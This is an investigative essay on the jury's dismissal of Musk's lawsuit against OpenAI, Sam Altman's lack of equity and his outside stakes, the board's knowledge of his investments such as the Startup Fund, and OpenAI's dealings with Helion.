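Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's conversion. He also wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), though other reports put the figure at $134 billion.

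OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions, had supported creating a for-profit company and had wanted to control it himself. They also argued that the charity had benefited greatly from the change. Their expert witness John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that OpenAI had taken $60 million and "grew it into $200 billion", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Molo cited Altman's outside investments as supporting evidence, arguing that Altman had exploited his position at OpenAI to make them more valuable. Molo also attacked Altman's honesty, which matters because much of the defence depends on Altman's word. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. Altman answered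 "I believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

### The verdict

Berg (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that both sides agreed before the trial to an advisory jury, which gives the judge its view of the facts but leaves the decision to the judge. They also agreed to split the trial so that the court would consider remedies separately from liability.

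On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He had filed the case on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022 respectively. Musk said he had discovered the betrayal in 2022, but the jury sided with OpenAI, which offered evidence that he knew about the change in its nonprofit status by 2021.

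The jurors found that the statute of limitations barred the first claim. Following the verdict form's instructions, they then skipped the questions about each defendant's fault and went to unjust enrichment, according to Exlitem. They found that claim time-barred too, which ended their work on the main claims. The claim against Microsoft failed along with those claims.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own that day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", which concerned when Musk knew enough to sue. The court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched themselves, or whether Altman's investments or recusals were proper.

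OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024 and its deal with Reddit in May of that year, well after both cut-off dates. The jurors' finding that Musk had known of his grievance in time to sue earlier must therefore have concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit rather than these deals.

Both sides nevertheless claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors made no such finding. They never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, but the jury had not found that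 they did so.

The verdict therefore removed a serious threat to Altman's job without clearing him of self-dealing. It also doesn't prevent a shareholder or a state attorney general from challenging a particular deal, because neither was a party to Musk's case and each deal has its own deadlines for legal challenges. Anyone bringing such a challenge could compare Altman's sworn account of his recusals with OpenAI's records.

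### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no public report that he had filed the appeal. He may still have time, because the deadline usually runs from the final judgment, which a judge can delay while other claims in the case remain open.

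Musk would find it difficult to win an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding about the dates, and appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong. If he did win, the case could go back for a decision on whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. Altman's stakes might come up again as evidence of his motives, but the court could rule on the alleged breach without judging whether OpenAI got a fair deal from Helion.

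Some of Musk's other claims are unresolved. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and any others that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex (2026). On 10 July Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, although the judge was sceptical of them. Those claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, so even a full trial might reveal little more about the companies Altman partly owns.

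## The case that the trouble lies in how Altman is paid

People who blame Altman's pay object that his wealth depends mostly on how other companies do. In their view, this problem would remain even if every deal OpenAI had signed was a good one and Altman had stayed out of all of them. They therefore do not need to show that he misused his position, as Musk's lawyers tried to do.

No one seems to have set out this argument in full. Jin and Clark made most of it in April 2026 by contrasting Altman's pay with what public companies usually offer. The attorneys general made a version of it when they complained of "limited alignment" between his interests and OpenAI's performance.

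### A token salary

As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must publicly report its officers' pay in a tax return. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, Altman earned $65,638, plus an estimated $48,036 in other compensation. He earned $76,001 in 2023, Fortune (2024) reported. Taylor, the chairman, received $140,000 in 2024 for an average of five hours a week, or about $540 an hour. Altman's salary comes to about $32 an hour for a 40-hour week.

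A salary that small can hardly influence a billionaire. The Musk trial revealed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI. If those stakes rose by 1%, he would gain about $20 million on paper, roughly 300 times his annual salary.

Altman has some financial reason to want OpenAI to prosper, because a growing OpenAI buys more from suppliers in which he owns shares. But his shares in a supplier would also rise if OpenAI overpaid it, and he has no OpenAI shares that would lose value as a result.

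Altman had been investing in startups for years before he took over at OpenAI, so his pay there does not explain why he invests. He might well own a third of Helion today even if OpenAI had given him billions of dollars in shares. The better argument is that OpenAI never gave him a stake large enough to compete with the ones he already had.

### What public companies usually do

The boards of public companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them partly in shares, as Business Today noted.

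The restriction limits what an executive could gain by favouring another company. Boards worry mainly about large stakes in particular businesses, so they usually don't object to an executive owning an index fund. An executive without a venture portfolio also has more time for the job.

An executive paid in shares loses money when the company does badly. Boards usually hand over the shares in stages over several years, which is called vesting. An executive who leaves or loses the job early typically gives up any unvested shares, and so has more to lose from misconduct.

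Altman has large outside stakes and no direct stake in OpenAI, the reverse of the usual arrangement for an executive. Each fact would matter much less without the other. An executive with neither outside stakes nor company shares has no reason to enrich a supplier, but has little financial reason to bargain hard with one either. An executive with both still has to weigh one holding against the other, and may favor the outside stake.

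This is a custom, not a law, and some well-known executives have ignored it. Musk ran Tesla, a public company, for years while owning a large part of SpaceX. But Tesla's shareholders knew about SpaceX when they bought their shares, and Musk owned enough of Tesla to lose a lot of money if it failed.

### How Altman came to hold no shares

OpenAI had no shares to give Altman when it began in 2015, because a nonprofit has no owners. Its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The for-profit subsidiary it set up in 2019 could offer staff a share of future profits, but Altman took no direct stake.

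Three of the senior people listed in the 2024 return held *profits interests*, which are worth nothing on the day a company grants them and gain value only if the company grows. OpenAI did not name the three. Altman was presumably not among them, since he has said for years that he holds no direct equity.

He has explained that choice in several ways. At a Senate hearing in May 2023 he said "I'm doing this because I love it." At a conference the next month he said he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount, through an old Y Combinator investment, according to Fortune (2023). He added that he had wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking. In 2024 Jin and colleagues reported another reason, that he did not want wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI.

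In September 2024, as OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional business, news reports said it might give Altman a large equity stake, which some put at 7% of the company. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he told employees there were no plans for a "giant" stake, a denial that did not rule out a smaller one.

The October 2025 recapitalisation replaced capped profit shares for investors and employees with ordinary shares. It would have been a natural time to grant Altman shares, but he received none.

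A year later he said he regretted going without equity. In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, he confirmed that he had no direct equity, only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through the Y Combinator investment, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He called the arrangement a "trust-destroying thing" and wished he had taken the stock. His regret was mainly about how he looks to other people, who find it hard to believe that anyone would do the job for nothing. Critics of his pay worry instead about his outside stakes, which would give him the same incentives even if everyone believed his explanation.

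No public report of a grant had appeared by early December 2026. The Foundation has filed a tax return for 2025, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted. Coverage has focused on the Foundation's wealth, and no outlet seems to have reported Altman's pay for that year. The return would not include a grant made in 2026 in any case.

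The Y Combinator interest may also have grown in value. OpenAI's valuation rose nearly fifteenfold, from $86 billion in early 2024 to $1.25 trillion in late 2026. Altman called the holding immaterial in 2023, but it could be worth several times more now, even if new share issues have diluted it. He has not said what it is worth, but it is probably still tiny compared with his stake in Helion.

### Shareholders who wanted someone else

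Jin and Clark reported in April 2026 that some OpenAI shareholders had privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through a listing. These shareholders had suggested Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as a possible successor. The reporters attributed both claims to "people familiar with the matter". The public does not know how many shareholders had doubts or how much of OpenAI they owned, so it is hard to tell whether this was a serious campaign or a few complaints.

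OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman and credited him with the company's success. Taylor called him "uniquely qualified" to lead it. They had good reason to say so before a listing, whatever they thought in private. But the largest investors' support still matters more than complaints from shareholders whose holdings may be small. By early December, the idea of replacing him did not seem to have led to any public action.

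The doubts may also have had little to do with his pay or his investments. Altman had handed over many of his management duties by then, and OpenAI's lead over its competitors was shrinking. When its top product executive, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave that month, she named four people to cover for her, and Altman was not one of them. OpenAI said he was concentrating on research, fundraising and computing capacity. A shareholder who knew nothing about Helion could have wanted an experienced public-company manager for these reasons.

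"Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," Altman said on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said he was partly excited for OpenAI to be a public company and partly thought it would be "really annoying".

Plenty of founders who own a lot of stock also dislike quarterly earnings calls, so the remark is weak evidence about his incentives. But a listing would reward Altman less than it would most founders, because it lets shareholders sell their stock and he has no direct holding to sell. He would still take on the extra work and the public scrutiny of his other investments. Shareholders therefore have reason to worry that he cares less than they do about when OpenAI lists and at what price. His lack of a direct holding also makes it harder to dismiss his decision to put off the listing, which Ma reported in September, as an attempt to get a better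 price for his own shares.

Replacing Altman with Taylor would not have ended conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, and the board would have had to decide what to do about his stake in the company.

### How large a grant would have to be

The obvious cure is to give Altman shares in OpenAI. An invented example shows how much that would achieve.

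Suppose a chief executive can bring about a deal that costs OpenAI $500 million and raises the value of the executive's shares in a supplier. If the executive owns 1% of OpenAI, they bear $5 million of the loss, so the deal leaves them worse off only if they gain less than $5 million on the supplier. More generally, the deal leaves them worse off only if the fraction of OpenAI they own is larger than their gain on the supplier divided by $500 million.

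| Executive's gain on the supplier | Share of OpenAI needed to cancel it | Value of that share at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1% | $12.5 billion |
| $35 million | 7% | $87.5 billion |
| $100 million | 20% | $250 billion |
| $500 million | 100% | $1.25 trillion |

Even the 7% stake that some reports mentioned in 2024 would outweigh a gain of at most $35 million. An owner of a third of Helion would gain $330 million from a $1 billion rise in its value, and the executive would need to own about two-thirds of OpenAI to cancel that gain.

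Supporters of a grant can fairly object that the example counts only a one-off loss. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $500 million every year, and investors valued OpenAI at 20 times its annual profit, the deal could reduce its valuation by $10 billion. An executive with a 1% stake would lose $100 million, enough to matter to them.

Vesting would help more. Suppose the executive's 1% has not vested, and they would lose all of it if the board found out about a bad deal and fired them. Even a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $125 million. But this works only if the executive believes the board would fire them. OpenAI's last attempt to fire Altman ended within days, and in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic termination.

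A grant might also make an outside gain less tempting, though it would not cancel the gain. A $100 million gain is 2.5% of a $4 billion fortune, but only about 0.6% of one that also includes $12.5 billion in OpenAI shares. I would not expect a board to rely on this, since very rich people often still want more money.

Reducing the outside stake is much more effective. If the executive owned 1% of the startup instead of a third, a $1 billion rise in its value would earn them $10 million, and they would need only 2% of OpenAI to cancel that gain. If they owned none of the startup, they would need no OpenAI shares.

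### A profit motive in a company with a charitable mission

The main objection to granting Altman shares is that he is supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and owning shares would give him a personal reason not to. If OpenAI held back a new model for safety reasons and its valuation fell by 10%, or $125 billion, Altman would currently lose nothing directly. If he owned 1% of the company, he would lose $1.25 billion.

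So a grant far too small to stop a bad supply deal could still strongly affect safety decisions. A typical supply contract changes OpenAI's value only slightly, while a decision to delay or withhold a major product could change it a great deal. The Foundation's control is also supposed to matter most in decisions of that kind.

Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission would still come first after OpenAI went public. Asked what would happen if the share price dropped because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls." He also said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Investors and the public have more reason to believe this from someone who would not lose billions of dollars by keeping his word.

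Altman's seat on the Foundation's board strengthens the objection. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Foundation's governance already alarms nonprofit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else, because it remains so closely tied to the company. If Altman received a grant, one of the charity's directors would make money when the company chose profit over the charity's purpose.

Supporters of a grant can reply that OpenAI has already become a commercial company. Its employees own shares, and Olson described a new board pressing harder for investor returns. The mission statement in the 2024 tax return, which Altman signed in November 2025, no longer includes the phrase about being "unconstrained" by financial return. It is reasonable to doubt that one executive's lack of shares can restrain a company whose investors and staff nearly all want it to be worth more.

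Altman's current arrangement also gives him less independence than it seems to. If OpenAI slowed down for safety reasons, it might buy less power and fewer chips, and the suppliers he partly owns could lose value. He would then lose money because of a cautious decision, even without owning a share of OpenAI.

Limiting his outside stakes therefore suits OpenAI better than giving him equity. He would no longer gain from a deal that was bad for the company, and he would not lose money by putting safety ahead of revenue. If the board wanted to pay him more in return, it could use cash, which would not rise and fall with the share price. Getting him to agree would be hard, because he would be giving up investments he has held for a decade or more, including what may be most of his fortune, to keep a job that pays $66,000 a year.

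## What OpenAI's directors knew about the investments

A board needs to know about its chief executive's outside investments to limit them or keep them from influencing its decisions. Directors who fired Altman in November 2023 have since said that he withheld information from them. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, says Altman is open about his investments. Both accounts could be true, because most of the directors changed after the firing, and so did the rules.

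### What the board said in November 2023

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI" (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). The announcement did not mention investments or give any examples.

People can fail to be candid by lying or by leaving out something the listener needed to know. Altman could have answered every question about his holdings truthfully and still left the directors unaware of most of them. The board's use of "consistently" pointed to a habit rather than a single discovery.

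The directors seem to have been no more specific in private. Altman testified in May 2026 that they told him only that he hadn't been consistently candid and would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He said there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

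### What Toner and McCauley said later

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, joined the board in 2021. In her first long interview about the firing, in May 2024, she said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and in some cases lied to them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She added that he could always explain away a single incident, but the four directors who fired him could eventually no longer believe what he told them.

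One of Helen Toner's examples was that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. Her other examples included the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors learned about on Twitter, and inaccurate information about safety procedures.

On 6 May 2026, jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched a video of Toner's deposition, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported her saying there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. She said a starting point was when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and fellow director, confided his worries about Altman. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever had been thinking about them for about a year before the firing. The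 directors learned who owned the Startup Fund only in the summer of 2023, so that discovery can't have started his doubts.

The next day the jurors saw testimony from Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018. She described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, according to Piedmont Exedra. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

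In her deposition, a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley one at a time, and she agreed that each had been a factor. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published the exchange after the court unsealed it in January. The incidents, as the lawyer described them, were:

- Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his claim that a safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4;
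- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped safety review;
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release;
- his false report that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board;
- his false claim that OpenAI's lawyers had excused another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

None of the six incidents is about Altman's investments. The investments may still have contributed to his firing, because the lawyer chose the incidents and Heath chose the excerpt, and either could have left them out. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which covers McCauley's testimony, reports that directors were also concerned about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest. But if his investments had been the main reason for firing him, they would probably have come up more often in a trial about whether OpenAI's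 leaders had enriched themselves.

### What unnamed sources said

The broadest claims about the investments come from anonymous sources. Jin and Clark wrote that some of the directors who fired Altman felt they couldn't tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI, because he had disclosed so little about his startups. This complaint covers his whole portfolio, while Toner's public complaint was about one fund. Only four directors voted to fire Altman, so "some" means two or three people at most.

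Altman's investments were therefore one reason among several, and probably not the main one. They made an existing problem worse, because directors who already doubted what Altman told them about safety reviews had little reason to trust him to report his own conflicts.

### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies. By May 2023 the fund had $175 million in commitments, some from outside investors such as Microsoft, and its holdings included the video editor Descript and the legal software company Harvey. Altman legally owned the fund, and neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). Altman once called it a "corporate venture fund", which normally means a fund that a company owns.

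In a typical venture fund, limited partners supply most of the money and a general partner controls it. The general partner usually charges a yearly fee and keeps about a fifth of the profit, known as carried interest. Altman held the general partner's position in OpenAI's Startup Fund. He also raised the money and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

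The directors learned almost by accident that Altman owned the fund, according to Toner's deposition. At a dinner, founders and investors asked Adam D'Angelo, a director who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and the exchange that followed revealed Altman's ownership. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the directors as surprised.

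Toner said the directors first worried about OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's engineers were giving time and expertise to the startups in the fund while the profits might go to other people. For example, if the fund owned 10% of a startup and free help from OpenAI's engineers raised the startup's value by $50 million, the fund's investors would gain $5 million on paper, but OpenAI would have paid the engineers.

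The directors also objected that Altman had not told them. He sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, which Toner defined as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She testified that the directors had learned he had "a financial stake in the fund".

OpenAI disputes that. It said in a statement, which Quartz reprinted, that the arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Someone can legally control money without any right to profit from it, as a treasurer does when a club's bank account is in their name.

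By the spring of 2024 the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. If everything above the original $175 million was profit, which it may not have been, carried interest at the usual one-fifth would have come to about $30 million. Altman took no fees or carried interest, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), and he testified that he never received any money from the fund.

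Altman probably did not profit from the fund directly. He denied under oath that he had received money from it, and the published part of Toner's deposition does not describe any payment or explain his stake. The fund's partnership agreement would show whether he ever had a right to a share. But the directors needed to know who controlled the fund even if he earned nothing from it, because someone who chooses a fund's investments can steer its money to startups in which he already owns shares.

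OpenAI has given more than one explanation for putting the fund in Altman's name. According to TBPN Digest, executives first told the directors that it was a temporary tax measure and then that it was faster. In February 2024 a spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI had wanted to start quickly and that this was the easiest way, given the company's structure. At the trial Altman gave a tax reason, saying that he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and that anyone else in the position would have caused "adverse tax consequences".

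Both explanations could be true. OpenAI may have chosen Altman over another executive for tax reasons, and it may have been in too much of a hurry to set up a better arrangement. Neither explains why Altman didn't tell the board, or why a temporary arrangement lasted more than two years.

The delay created a risk for OpenAI because Altman still legally owned the fund that carried the company's name when the board fired him. Axios asked OpenAI whether any contract would have prevented him from keeping the fund if he had not been reinstated, and the company did not answer.

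Altman no longer owned or controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, according to an SEC filing dated 29 March 2024. Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, took over its management.

### The conflict that Altman raised himself

When the old board discussed conflicts of interest, it focused mainly on its own members' ties to rival AI companies. Toner testified that the directors had agreed nobody on the board should be closely involved with a company training advanced language models that would compete with OpenAI's.

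In April 2023, Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. Quora's chatbot, Poe, used models from OpenAI and some of its competitors, but Quora was not training such models itself, so Toner thought D'Angelo was clearly within the limit. She came to believe that Altman and Greg Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing the company.

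Toner's account shows that Altman knew how to raise a conflict of interest with the board in writing, though she is not a neutral witness and he may have seen D'Angelo's position differently. A few months later, the directors found out about the Startup Fund because D'Angelo had asked about it, not because Altman had raised it. The limit Toner described wouldn't have covered most of Altman's own conflicts, which involve OpenAI's suppliers and partners.

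### What the old board knew about Helion

The best evidence that Altman told the board about an important holding comes from Shivon Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness. Zilis, the mother of several of Musk's children, was an OpenAI director until 2023. She testified about a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, the fusion company. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she said the board knew that Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, and that neither man voted on the deal. Her evidence on this point is persuasive because she disliked the proposal and had no obvious reason to protect Altman.

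Altman probably made the approach to the board that Zilis described in late 2022, since she left the board the following year. Toner and McCauley were already directors at the time. It is therefore hard to argue that the old board knew nothing about Altman's investments, though Zilis's reported testimony doesn't show whether the directors knew how much of Helion he owned.

Toner testified that Altman also told directors he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to OpenAI's board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner took the episode as a sign that Altman disregarded the board's independence.

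The evidence about Helion is consistent with the complaint of Jin and Clark's sources. Altman may have told the directors about a stake whenever a deal came up, but never given them a full list of his investments. The directors would then have depended on him to notice and mention each conflict, whereas a full list would have let them check proposed suppliers themselves. His portfolio was far too large for a director to remember from occasional conversations.

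In 2023, the directors knew about Altman's stake in Helion, at least in outline, but they had gone more than a year without knowing that he owned a fund with OpenAI's name on it. They probably had no full list of his investments. It isn't clear whether they ever asked for one, though a more assertive board would have.

### What WilmerHale found

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. They briefed the committee several times.

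OpenAI published a summary of the review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had led to the firing, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. It concluded that the directors had been entitled to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

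According to the summary, Altman was not fired over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The summary doesn't mention his investments or the Startup Fund. "OpenAI's finances" refers only to the company's money, so the summary leaves open whether his undisclosed interests contributed to the loss of trust.

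McCauley's evidence shows that WilmerHale's list rules out few explanations for the firing. Four of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews or the appointment of a safety expert, yet WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. Both can be true if the directors objected mainly to what Altman had told them, not to the risk from the products. Similarly, they may have minded his silence about his investments more than the investments themselves.

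Gerut wrote that the summary laid to rest speculation that Altman had been "up to something nefarious", but also that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, which weakens the first point. According to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened.

OpenAI started defending Altman's disclosures well before WilmerHale finished. Less than two weeks after the committee hired the firm, Fortune's *University of Michigan wrote Sam Altman venture capital firm $75 million check* (2023) quoted OpenAI as saying that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". His portfolio included several hundred companies, which makes "occasional" an odd description.

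### The new policy and the audit committee

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced that it had adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and set up more board committees. It did not describe what was wrong with the earlier conflict policy or what it had changed.

The announcement named only one of the new committees, the one that would deal with mission and strategy. The audit committee's role in reviewing conflicts became public later, through statements and reporting.

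Neither the announcement nor the letter that James Comer sent for the House Oversight Committee in May 2026 identifies the audit committee's members. When OpenAI announced the changes, the board had six directors besides Altman:

- Bret Taylor;
- Adam D'Angelo;
- Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation;
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony;
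- Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart.

Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on, so the new board had at least one member who knew first-hand how the old board had learned about the Startup Fund. Simo, an outside director, later became an OpenAI executive.

McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the firing. She hesitantly recalled hearing that Taylor himself had mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat. If this second-hand account is accurate, Taylor was candid about the relationship, but the board still chose him as its leader.

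Altman described part of the new system in his 2025 deposition, when a lawyer asked which of the companies he had invested in while at Y Combinator had done business with OpenAI. "Our conflicts committee keeps track of all this and could tell you," Altman answered, presumably meaning the audit committee. If he was right, the directors by then had a record of at least some of his stakes.

The contents of that record depend on what counts as doing business. In the same deposition, which Heath excerpted, Altman said that OpenAI had "not yet done business with Helion" but meant to if Helion's fusion technology worked. The two companies had signed an agreement in 2024, but OpenAI had not bought any power, so his answer is defensible. However, a committee that used the same definition could leave Helion, his most valuable known holding, off its list of OpenAI's business partners.

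The text of the strengthened policy, the audit committee's findings and WilmerHale's full findings were still private in the spring of 2026. Like Comer, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had asked about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest protections. Their letter to the company was mostly about safety and whistleblowers.

### What the present directors know

Altman's approach to the rocket maker Stoke Space in 2025 tests the new system because his family office held shares in the company. Some coverage suggests, on thin evidence, that not all of OpenAI's directors knew about the talks. According to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), some employees and board members were "unaware of or uncomfortable with" his proposals on Helion and Stoke. That wording doesn't make clear whether any director was unaware, or of which proposal.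 Business Today's longer summary of the same Wall Street Journal article did not mention uninformed directors.

Even if some directors didn't know, Altman may not have broken any rule. Chief executives have many early conversations that lead nowhere, and boards don't expect to hear about all of them. The audit committee might also have known when other directors did not. Whether Altman broke a rule depends on the unpublished policy. If it required him to report a conflict before he first contacted a company, silence about Stoke would have been a breach. He might have had nothing to report yet if the policy only required him to do so before the board voted.

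The policy's definition of an interest also matters. Jin and Clark described Altman as a Stoke shareholder through Hydrazine, while Business Today wrote that his husband had made the investment through it. A good policy would cover investments by either spouse, since a couple can share the gain. A policy limited to the executive's own holdings might miss an investment made by his husband.

The present directors are probably better informed than those who fired Altman. The audit committee is assigned to keep track of his investments, and both he and Taylor have testified that Altman reports his interests. Lawyers at the trial showed a list of his stakes in nine of OpenAI's business partners. The list shows that the information could be compiled by 2026, but not that the audit committee had compiled it.

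Most of the evidence for this improvement comes from Altman and from the chairman who supports him. It is strongest for companies that already have agreements with OpenAI and much weaker for those Altman has only begun to approach, when a warning would be most useful to the directors. Knowing when Altman first suggested a deal to Stoke and when he first told the audit committee about the shares would settle much of the question for that company.

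## Whether recusal worked in the Helion deals

Helion, a fusion company, is the best test of Altman's recusals because it is his most valuable known holding and has dealt with OpenAI repeatedly. OpenAI has signed two agreements with Helion and refused to invest in it. Altman has also explained under oath what he meant when he said he had recused himself.

Helion has never sold any electricity. Its machines fire two rings of plasma, a superheated gas, at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour and compress them until atomic nuclei fuse. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* explains that the expanding plasma should then push against a magnetic field and generate current directly in coils around the machine. Most other designs would boil water to drive a turbine. If Helion's method works, it would recover most of the electricity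 it uses for each pulse, so it would need less fusion to produce a net gain. Helion has published no results showing that Polaris, its seventh prototype, produces more electricity than it uses.

### From Altman's first shares to the 2024 power agreement

Jin and Clark wrote that Altman had been a Helion shareholder since 2014, while Altman testified that he first invested in 2015. Both dates are at least seven years before he brought Helion to OpenAI's board. He had recruited Helion into Y Combinator, which he ran at the time, and he became Helion's chairman in 2015, according to GeekWire.

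In 2021 Altman supplied $375 million of Helion's $500 million funding round, his largest personal investment (Axios, 2024). He told the Wall Street Journal that he visited the company at least once a month (Fortune, 2023).

Altman was Helion's chairman and main backer when he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company. He testified that he vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board knew about his stake and that he did not vote on the proposed energy deal.

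Zilis was still uneasy about the proposal, calling it "super out of left field" and an outlier among the deals the board had considered, according to Local News Matters (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she questioned why OpenAI would place a "major bet on a speculative technology". The episode shows a limit of recusal, because Altman abstained from the vote but had already brought Helion to the directors and recommended it.

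OpenAI does not seem to have signed anything with Helion at that stage. Microsoft signed first, agreeing to buy electricity from Helion's first power plant in a deal Helion announced in May 2023. In June 2024 the Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing buying "vast quantities of electricity" from Helion, and that Altman had recused himself from the talks. GeekWire pointed out that he was still Helion's chairman.

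The two companies signed their first agreement that year. It lets OpenAI buy energy from Helion if the fusion technology works, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. By then Adam D'Angelo was the only independent director left from 2022. So unless Altman repeated what he had said two years earlier, most of the directors who could have approved the agreement had not heard him vouch for Helion.

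### The request to SoftBank

In January 2025, Helion announced its next funding round, which raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Jin and Clark wrote that Altman took part. They also reported, citing one unnamed person, that he asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

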